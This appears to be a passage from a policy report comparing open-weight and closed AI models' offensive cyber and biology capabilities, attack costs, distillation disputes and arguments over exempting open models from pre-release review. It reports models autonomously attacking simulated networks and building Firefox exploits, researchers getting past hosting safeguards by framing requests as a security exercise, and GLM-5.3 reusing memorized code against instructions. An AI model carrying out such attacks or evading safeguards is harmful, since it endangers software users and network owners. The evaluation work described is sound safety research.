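But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, there was no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers had deliberately left a route through.

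Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran K3 on its own computers and reports similarly mixed results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, the company's set of attacks with many dependent steps. GLM-5.2 had often got through the early stages but never finished. K3 made some progress on a harder set of challenges, which involve finding new flaws in real software, but solved none of them.

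At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench. Closed models began to solve some of it in early 2026, and K3 followed within months. Irregular still found that the best closed models had a clear advantage, which it thought came more from reliability over long operations than from greater knowledge of security.

### The developer's claims for GLM-5.3

Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 made the lag look very short on one test. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark about software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Mythos 5 came out less than three months before GLM-5.3's weights. But Z.ai also reported 54.4% on ExploitBench, well below the leading American models' July average of 76%.

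Z.ai worked with two universities and several Chinese security firms to test the model on real software. They found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 projects, including more than 1,000 of medium or high risk. So many experts took part that it's hard to say what the model could have done without them.

Barry's longer estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from Epoch's Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability. One good result inflates an index less than it inflates a single benchmark, so this is probably a better estimate of the lag than the CyberGym comparison. It also roughly agrees with a separate study, summarised in 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, which estimated that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind. The researchers estimated how long tasks take people, with help from ten security professionals, then worked out how long a task each model could handle. The best models had an even chance of completing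 tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours.

Outside testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a big improvement on GLM-5.2. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

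Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model had used the program's code as memorized from training. A model that has memorized the original can spot what someone has changed, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so this doesn't necessarily make the lag look shorter than it is. But it does make bug-finding scores a worse guide to what any model could do with software it has never seen.

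### Kimi K3.1 Pro on better-defended networks

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) gave the first results for an open-weight model on three new simulated networks with stronger security. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which represented the frontier of closed models in June, and AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details. One network represents a small company that has followed basic official advice, with antivirus software on every machine and weak login methods disabled. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. K3.1 Pro finished in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no passwords. K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, while Mythos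 5's best attempt reached step 21. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Faisal puts the lag at about four and a half months, counting from the launch of Moonshot's hosted service. The weights came out in November, nearly five months after Mythos 5.

K3.1 Pro matched the June frontier on these networks despite Moonshot's filtering, but the filtering may still have worked. Moonshot had measured its effect on exploit development, which AISI didn't test here, and an unfiltered version might have done better on the networks too.

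### What an attack costs

Open-weight models are usually cheaper to run than closed ones. In AISI's July study, one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

A model that needs fewer tokens can be cheaper overall even if each token costs more, so AISI also compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, and Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much, at $12.50. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so its own bills may have differed.

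Low prices can make up for a low success rate. If each attempt has the same chance of working, then on average:

*cost of one success = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success*

Each successful K3.1 Pro run in AISI's December tests cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, a successful attack costs about $420 when one attempt in ten succeeds and $140 when three in ten do. The real figures may be higher, because a model that gets stuck can keep using tokens until it reaches the limit. A low price also doesn't help an attacker if the model has no chance of getting past some step, so 71 DeepSeek runs, bought for the price of one Opus run, could all fail.

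An attacker on a real network can't start over after a failed attempt, as in a simulation, and ten noisy failures might alert its defenders. But criminals who don't care which company they rob can try ten companies once each.

These prices are also for hosted services, and an attacker who wants privacy has to pay more. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips. The attacker would also need some spare memory, so three servers with eight chips each is more realistic. Renting them at $3 per chip per hour would cost $72 an hour. An organised criminal group could afford that, but most hobbyists couldn't for long.

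Smaller models need much less equipment. In *A year to fix security*, jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings could run GLM 5.3-flash day and night. But Irregular tested the full GLM-5.3, and a lighter version might not do as well. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the general performance of frontier models within a year, so the cost of privately running a model with a given ability tends to fall quickly.

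### Biology

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in August 2025 provide one of the few direct comparisons of open-weight and closed models on dangerous biology. One test covered troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up in a laboratory. The larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, a closed OpenAI model, according to Zhang. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which people could already download, did about as well as gpt-oss.

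o3 was less than four months older than gpt-oss, so the lag on this test was short. The best models were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. That sounds alarming, but answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and someone who gets good advice can still fail at the bench. A test on which several models come close to the experts also has little room to show which of them is more dangerous.

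The evidence from 2026 is more limited. AISI's July study and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI scored these answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so a long, confident and wrong answer would have scored well. To judge the risk from people who remove a model's refusals, reviewers would need to know how accurate the answers are.

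General science tests provide limited evidence about dangerous capabilities. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. The score shows that the model knows a lot of science, but the test was not designed to measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

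Anthropic's assessment of a closed model gives some reason to want better tests of open-weight ones. Zhang notes that in February 2026 the company couldn't confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. If open-weight models trailed in biology by the same four to seven months as in AISI's hacking tests, one matching Opus 4.6 in biology would have appeared between June and September. But the lag may differ between the two fields. A trial comparing what people can do with and without a current open-weight model would be much better evidence.

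### Why a model that trails can still be dangerous

A lag compares one model with others. The harm somebody can do depends on what the model can do and on how well the target is defended, and neither of those follows from its rank. If closed models first gain a dangerous ability on some date, and open-weight models trail by a steady lag, then:

*date when anyone can download the ability = date when closed models gained it + lag*

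The lag determines how long defenders have to prepare. It doesn't make the ability any less harmful when it arrives.

Open-weight models have been improving at hacking for as long as testers have measured them. On Cybench, an older benchmark, DeepSeek R1 from January 2025 scored 17%, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out about ten months later, scored 40%, according to CAISI. ExploitBench shows a faster rise in the summer of 2026:

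| Model | Access | Released | ExploitBench score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Closed, selected users only | April 2026 | 57% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | June 2026 | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | July 2026 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights | August 2026 | 54% | Z.ai |

GLM-5.3 was no closer to the frontier than GLM-5.2, according to Epoch's estimate for the newer model and AISI's for the older one, but it scored about two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it could build complete, sophisticated exploits by itself. By September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. Researchers with no competing model to sell have also produced working exploits with GLM-5.3.

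*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch with the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code for security fixes before it delivers them to users, and a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version came out, and the model built working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. The attacks gave access to files on a user's computer if the user just visited a web page.

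Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, because the researchers also had to build a realistic test environment and do a lot of preliminary work. An attacker starting from nothing would pay some of the same costs, but only once. The researchers told the model it was doing a security exercise, and no hosting company's safeguards stopped them.

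Epoch published this finding two weeks after its estimate of GLM-5.3's lag. The two results are compatible, because a model can be half a year behind the best ones and still break into a popular browser.

The researchers also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, and none succeeded. They don't claim that open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. The attacks on the most recent versions relied on an unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed in the October 27 release.

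A model can be close to the frontier without being dangerous. For example, gpt-oss was one of the best open-weight models of August 2025, but it was so weak at hacking that a review would have prevented little hacking risk.

A lag of several months behind closed models isn't enough on its own to justify exempting open-weight models from review. The lag matters for marginal risk, but a closed model with the same ability may have filters and monitoring, or its developer may offer it only to selected users. The exemption's supporters would also need to show that the open-weight model can't do serious harm, or that attackers already have something just as useful.

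Defenders can also change how much ability an attacker needs. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw after its fix is published. The third network in AISI's December tests had no deliberate weaknesses, and a security review had found no known way in. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each failed to complete the attack in 12 attempts. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every completed run. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

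## How capability gains reach smaller developers

An ability that first appears in an expensive closed model usually reaches downloadable models within months, and models small enough to run on a gaming computer within about a year. Smaller developers catch up by copying published methods, hiring people who know unpublished ones, waiting for computing to get cheaper, training on stronger models' outputs, and building on released weights. They could also steal a closed model's weights. Nobody has measured how much each route contributes, and the routes overlap, so estimates for each can't be added together.

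Reviewers who test only closed frontier models examine an ability once, near the start of its spread, and don't test any of the open-weight models that later gain it.

### Published methods and people who change jobs

Developers can copy a new capability within months. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. Part of what these labs learned from o1 was that such models could be built, which made them worth spending money on.

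However, both attempts at copying succeeded, and failed attempts get much less attention. These examples are therefore better evidence of how fast this route can be than of how fast it usually is.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral. But the leading labs can outbid almost anyone, with OpenAI and Anthropic paying junior researchers around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Chinese labs partly make up for this by sharing more. Lambert describes them as deliberately building on each other's work, while researchers in Silicon Valley swap technical secrets with friends after hours.

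A lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still have to train a new model, which might take three months. It would probably need longer, because MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy a known method. Published methods also help the leading labs, which read the same papers. Epoch doubts that copying methods could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power.

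### The falling price of a given score

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the cost of reaching a given test score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens the model used on a test by the archived price per token. For the models that offered the best value at the time, the cost fell by a factor of five to ten each year on science and mathematics tests. The estimate for programming was similar but much less certain because it rested on only 21 prices.

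Cheaper chips and stronger competition explain part of the fall. To remove their effects, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because any company can host them, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. They count better training data and distillation as algorithmic improvements, so this figure includes some of the gains from the next route.

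*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives a lower estimate, based on weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. It found that the price of a given level of quality falls by about 70% a year, or a factor of 3.3. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, so buyers pay less mainly by switching to newer ones.

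Prices fell fastest for the highest scores. On the science test, the price of scoring in the top range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. If the cost of hacking falls at the general rate of five- to tenfold a year, an attack like the ones Epoch AI built against Firefox for about $1,000 each would cost $100 to $200 a year later. This is only a rough guide, because Gundlach and colleagues didn't study hacking.

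All of these are prices for running a model. A developer that wants to build one also has to pay for training, and the evidence on training costs is weaker. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computing to train R1, its open-weight reasoning model, as OpenAI used for o1, but the o1 figure is a guess. At the high end, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2026) suggests that the computing needed to match an older model could fall sixtyfold in a year. A commenter on that post noted that reasoning models make such figures harder to interpret, because a developer can now use less computing in training and more each time the model answers.

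### Training on a stronger model's answers

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it many prompts, saves the replies and trains its own model to write similar ones. Replies that include the working are often much more useful for training than bare answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta that initially solved fewer than 1% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and correct answers raised this to 3%, whereas training on worked solutions by closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google raised it to 52–55%.

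On a harder set of problems, the answers alone raised the model's score from 1% to 11%, and the worked solutions raised it only slightly more, to between 12% and 16%. A small model can quickly learn to set out its working as a stronger one does but may still be unable to solve the problems the stronger one can.

Developers of closed models can make distillation harder by showing customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. Summaries were less useful than the full reasoning in the experiment, but the small model still learned from them. Developers can also keep their best models off the market, since nobody can distil a model they can't query. A pre-release review of a closed model also prevents distillation for up to 30 days.

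### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

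Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses and account records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month, according to Just Security.

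On July 22, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 (Reuters, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). Kratsios called this stealing, though he said the same week that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem" (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Critics replied that there was no evidence for the claim about Moonshot and that a model's outputs aren't copyrighted (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026).

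Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. But Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on June 9, before Commerce Department restrictions led it to withdraw the model, so the real gap was about five weeks. That is still too short to build K3 from nothing, but Moonshot could have given a nearly finished model a last round of training on Fable's outputs.

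Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had already denied on July 21 that K3 was a small distilled model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang credited the company's own inventions, including a training method that he said got the results of 40 trillion tokens of data from 20 trillion. His account addresses the charge that K3 is a copy, but it doesn't rule out that distillation contributed to the model.

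Moonshot's best support comes from Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at its competitor OpenAI, who attacked K3 for other reasons but conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat Claude Opus 4.8 and trailed Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Copying older Claude models would probably not have been enough to reach that level.

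There is fairly detailed evidence that Chinese labs queried Claude in bulk, though it comes from a company that competes with them. The public evidence that Moonshot used Fable for K3 is much weaker. Neither accusation establishes how much the models improved as a result.

### Why nobody knows how much distillation contributes

Epoch thinks MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. That is roughly 7,700 tokens per exchange. If the other labs' exchanges were equally long:

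*Moonshot: 3.4 million × 7,700 ≈ 26 billion tokens*

*DeepSeek: 150,000 × 7,700 ≈ 1.2 billion tokens*

For comparison, around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. By this rough measure, MiniMax and Moonshot had plenty of material and DeepSeek had rather little, at least from Claude. Lambert has said that 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model late in training.

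Converting token counts into a measure of ability is much harder. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models (Alibaba's open-weight series), the saving in computing depended on the test used to measure it. It was several-fold on one science test and more than a hundredfold on one mathematics test. Olmo 3, another open model trained partly through distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but other methods also contributed to that result.

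Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. Distillation may matter less than it used to, because developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. A lab can use a closed model to write the tasks or grade the attempts, but it still has to pay to run the attempts.

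A lab could measure distillation's share properly by training the same model twice, once with the closed model's outputs and once without. Moonshot ran this kind of comparison for security data when it built K3.1 Pro. A lab accused of distillation has little reason to publish one, because that would mean admitting to it. Even the version trained without those outputs might still learn from closed models, since the public web now contains a lot of text they wrote.

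### Whether distillation explains K3's weak hacking scores

Kimi K3 did well on general tests but never achieved the most serious outcome on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who trained on Claude's answers would collect many examples of programming but very few of exploit writing. The British and American testers switched off the filters on the closed models, so they measured skills that a distiller would have had little chance to copy.

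The mechanism is plausible, but the test results fit other explanations equally well. GLM-5.2 scored lower than K3 on ExploitBench and, like K3, never achieved the most serious outcome. Yet its developer, Z.ai, was not among the labs Anthropic accused in February. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking ability than into the general tests that customers look at. Filters also have little to do with reliability over long operations, which Irregular saw as the closed models' main advantage.

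Three months later, the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro was far better at writing exploits, which Moonshot attributed to its own training data and practice tasks. If filters on closed models did keep this skill out of K3, they delayed it by about three months, which also limits how much that explanation matters.

That delay would still have some value. Filters on a closed model would protect people from that model's own users and also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight models. Reviewers who helped a closed developer strengthen its filters would therefore reduce the risk from open models they never tested.

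### Starting from someone else's weights

Once a developer publishes weights, others can skip most of the training. In September 2024 Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 47% on the science test GPQA Diamond. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained it further on outputs from its own R1 model, and the score rose to 62%. Nine days later a team from Stanford and other institutions released s1-32B, built on the same Qwen weights, which scored 60%, according to data from Epoch AI. A university group thus came close to OpenAI's o1-mini, a closed model less than five months old that scored between 60% and 62%.

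Building on an existing open-weight model is fast because each developer pays only for its own changes, and the previous developer doesn't have to agree or know. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded were general-purpose models less than a year old, according to Özcan and colleagues.

People who build on a model inherit its flaws, including any weakness to attacks, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. If a reviewer found such a flaw before the first release, fixing it then could spare thousands of later developers from inheriting it. This benefit of review is separate from preventing misuse, and attackers have no reason to undo the fix.

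Further training also makes it hard to decide what counts as a new model. A review of Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024 would have been badly out of date by January 2025, even though nobody had replaced the original.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copied a closed model's weights would immediately get all of its abilities without having to train a model, and would avoid the developer's filters and monitoring. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week.

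The accusations against Moonshot and the other labs are about using a service's answers, not taking model weights, though officials call both "stealing." If someone did steal the weights of a closed model that reviewers had approved partly because of its filters, that model would pose the same risks as an open one. Reviewers of closed models therefore have good reason to check how well the developer guards the weights and to test the model without its filters.

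### What stays with the largest companies

None of these routes gives a small developer the computing power for the largest training runs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Export controls on chips widen the gap for Chinese labs, although Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that the Commerce Department is investigating whether some labs obtained restricted chips anyway.

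The best open-weight models are also getting harder to run. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, up from 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek's largest model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to a comment on *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*. This reduces computation but not memory use, because all 2.8 trillion have to stay loaded. At $72 an hour, renting enough servers to run K3 privately would cost about $52,000 a month.

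Serving many people at once is harder still. Within 48 hours of launching K3, Moonshot received so many requests that it stopped accepting new individual subscribers. The price of reaching a given benchmark score is falling, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the current best model rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer.

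A small company can avoid the cost of private hardware by renting access to a hosted model. In July the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight and from Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Renting suits most legitimate users well. Criminals can rent too, but the hosting company can see their requests and cut them off. The cost of private hardware therefore prevents some misuse of the largest open-weight models, until a smaller model becomes equally capable.

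### From o1 to a gaming card in seven months

In August 2025 Epoch compared the best closed models with open-weight models that fit on a single top-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The small models matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Users can fit a 32-billion-parameter model on such a card by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up about 16 gigabytes.

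The data behind that comparison make it possible to follow a single level of ability, a score of at least 71% on GPQA Diamond:

| Stage | Model | Release date | Score | Days after o1 | Tested under a review of closed frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First closed release | OpenAI's o1 | December 5, 2024 | 75% | 0 | Yes |
| First open release | DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 71.5% | 46 | No |
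| One gaming card | LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 15, 2025 | 74% | 222 | No |

R1 was free to download but far too large for a home computer. It took another 176 days for a model at the same level, EXAONE, to run on one. Epoch's comparison may understate the gap between o1 and R1 because it doesn't include the o1 preview, which OpenAI released on September 12, 2024. R1 came 130 days after the preview, the same lag that Raschka found on a different index, and EXAONE came ten months after it.

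Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the delay in practical ability may be longer than test scores suggest. Distilled models also lose more ability the smaller they get. DeepSeek's Qwen-based versions of R1 scored 62% on GPQA Diamond with 32 billion parameters, 49% with 7 billion and 34% with 1.5 billion. K3 would need almost 90 times fewer parameters to fit on a gaming card, and Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

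GPQA tests science and the American review measures hacking, but the same three stages would apply. Reviewers of o1 could have warned defenders that this level of ability had arrived and would probably spread. With a 30-day review, the warning would have come about 11 weeks before anyone could download a similar model and more than eight months before one ran on a gaming card. Giving that warning doesn't depend on reviewing any open-weight model, which is a point in favour of the exemption.

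But the warning would have been vague. Reviewers couldn't have learned from testing o1 when R1 would appear, whether its refusals worked, or whether it was unusually good at something dangerous. They could have learned the last two only by testing R1 itself, and DeepSeek would have had to volunteer for that.

Extending the review to frontier-level open models would add the second stage but not the third. The best closed model scored 87% by July 2025, so EXAONE was well behind the frontier when it brought o1-level performance to a gaming card. A fixed threshold would have covered EXAONE. It would also have covered a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached 71% two weeks later, and every better model since.

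## Whom a delay holds back

A 30-day review would keep an open-weight model from everyone who planned to download it, including people who defend hospitals and maintain software. Attackers with money and skill can use something else in the meantime. If defenders have fewer alternatives than attackers, a delay can do more harm than good, in which case exempting open-weight models lowers risk. This is the best argument for the exemption because it can hold even when the model is dangerous and the reviewers are competent.

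### The marginal-risk argument

The argument starts from the marginal risk of a release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing this risk and applies them to automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders used the same tools, and many also paid outsiders to report bugs.

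The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open-weight model. They also doubted that monitoring a closed model would reliably catch misuse, because a criminal and a security engineer can make the same request. They concluded that the marginal risk was low.

Applying the same six steps to faked sexual images led to the opposite conclusion. Open-weight image models were already causing considerable harm because non-experts could use fine-tuned versions, sometimes on a phone, to make pictures of specific people.

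Kapoor and colleagues gave hacking its low rating in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, so the rating needs new evidence before anyone applies it to 2026.

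Kapoor and colleagues also found that six of seven earlier misuse studies were too incomplete to show that open models had added risk. The evidence hasn't improved much, since Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing alternatives. People who say a new model adds little risk, or a lot, are therefore often guessing.

### Disputes about the baseline

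The usual objection is that small additions to risk add up, and it is stronger when many developers make them. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* gives the example of ten companies that each raise risk by 1% in a month, for a total of about 10%. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* recommended first setting a stable limit on tolerable risk, then judging each release against it.

A developer can compare its model with the technology of 2023 or with the most dangerous model already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that AI companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed 2023 baseline could hold back a careful developer while its rivals take fewer precautions, and that a moving one allows "risk creep".

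OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows how the baseline for judging new open-weight models changes. The company justified the release partly by comparing gpt-oss with models that people could already download. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open-weight models within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

Another objection is that a second model with the same flaws as the first can do extra harm if it brings in new users, even though it adds no new ability. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that accidents, such as bad health advice, probably increase with use.

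Marginal risk is still the right thing to measure, but it's an awkward basis for exempting a whole category of models. It can differ for each model and each threat, and somebody has to test a model before release to measure it. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for the downsides of not releasing a model, both of which the argument about delay requires.

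### Three groups and their substitutes

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model of three groups to supply the missing comparison. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a model released abroad. Opportunists have few resources and mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect systems, and they often can't get a model in the ways sophisticated attackers can.

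Commey models how long sophisticated attackers and defenders would each wait for an adequate substitute if a developer withheld its model. He assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding one at any moment, with a yearly rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. His illustrative rates of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up.

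Commey then works out how much time each group can expect to have the ability while the developer withholds the model. He discounts later years at a rate ρ, so that time with the ability counts for less the later it comes:

*discounted time with the ability = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))*

With ρ at 0.35, this comes to 2.09 discounted years for attackers and 1.90 for defenders. Withholding the model therefore gives attackers an advantage of about 0.18 discounted years, or roughly two months. Commey calls this "access inversion", and it happens whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders. When defenders are faster, they gain the advantage instead.

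This result is about withholding a model indefinitely, and a 30-day review leaves much less time for an inversion. At Commey's rates, the review would hold back sophisticated attackers and defenders almost equally, because 92% of the attackers and 94% of the defenders would still have no substitute after 30 days.

The time horizon matters even more if the model is more useful for attack than for defence. Commey's illustrative values give attackers a slightly larger direct gain, 1.10 compared with 0.95 for defenders. With those values, sophisticated attackers gain more ability than defenders from immediate release over 30 days, and defenders gain more only over periods longer than about seven months.

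The exemption's supporters have a better case if attackers already have a substitute for the new model, because reviewing it would then delay defenders but not attackers. Attackers could easily have a substitute if the new open-weight model trails closed ones, provided they can get past the closed models' filters. They are much less likely to have one if the open-weight model leads the field.

### When release beats control

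The faster attackers find substitutes, the less harm a developer prevents by withholding its model. In a simplified version of the model, Commey derives the rate above which release becomes the better choice. Suppose first that attackers would never find a substitute, so that control works as well as it can. Let θ be the advantage of control over release in that case, divided by all the harm sophisticated attackers would do if they had the ability from the start. The threshold is:

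*λ\* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)*

If θ is 0.75 and ρ is 0.35, the threshold is 1.05 a year, so release is better if attackers would find a substitute in less than about 11 months on average. The threshold falls if a wider group of defenders does more useful work with the model, because that makes release more valuable.

Sometimes there is no threshold, and the same policy is better however fast sophisticated attackers are. If opportunists would do enough damage, or the irreversible harm is large enough, θ reaches 1 and that policy is control. If the ordinary benefits of access are large enough, it is release.

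The argument that delay mostly hurts defenders is weakest when applied to opportunists. They have few substitutes, so a public release gives them nearly the whole benefit of the model. Still, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that some hackers had been buying malicious models, jailbreak prompts and stolen access keys from other criminals. With GLM-5.2 they could build their own tools, according to Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon. The release saved them money and the risk of being cheated by a supplier, but they could already buy some of what it gave them.

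### Why removable safeguards can still help

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove a downloaded model's safeguards but many opportunists won't bother. In his illustrative example, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's defensive value by 13%. They are worth having if the misuse they deter outweighs the legitimate work they obstruct.

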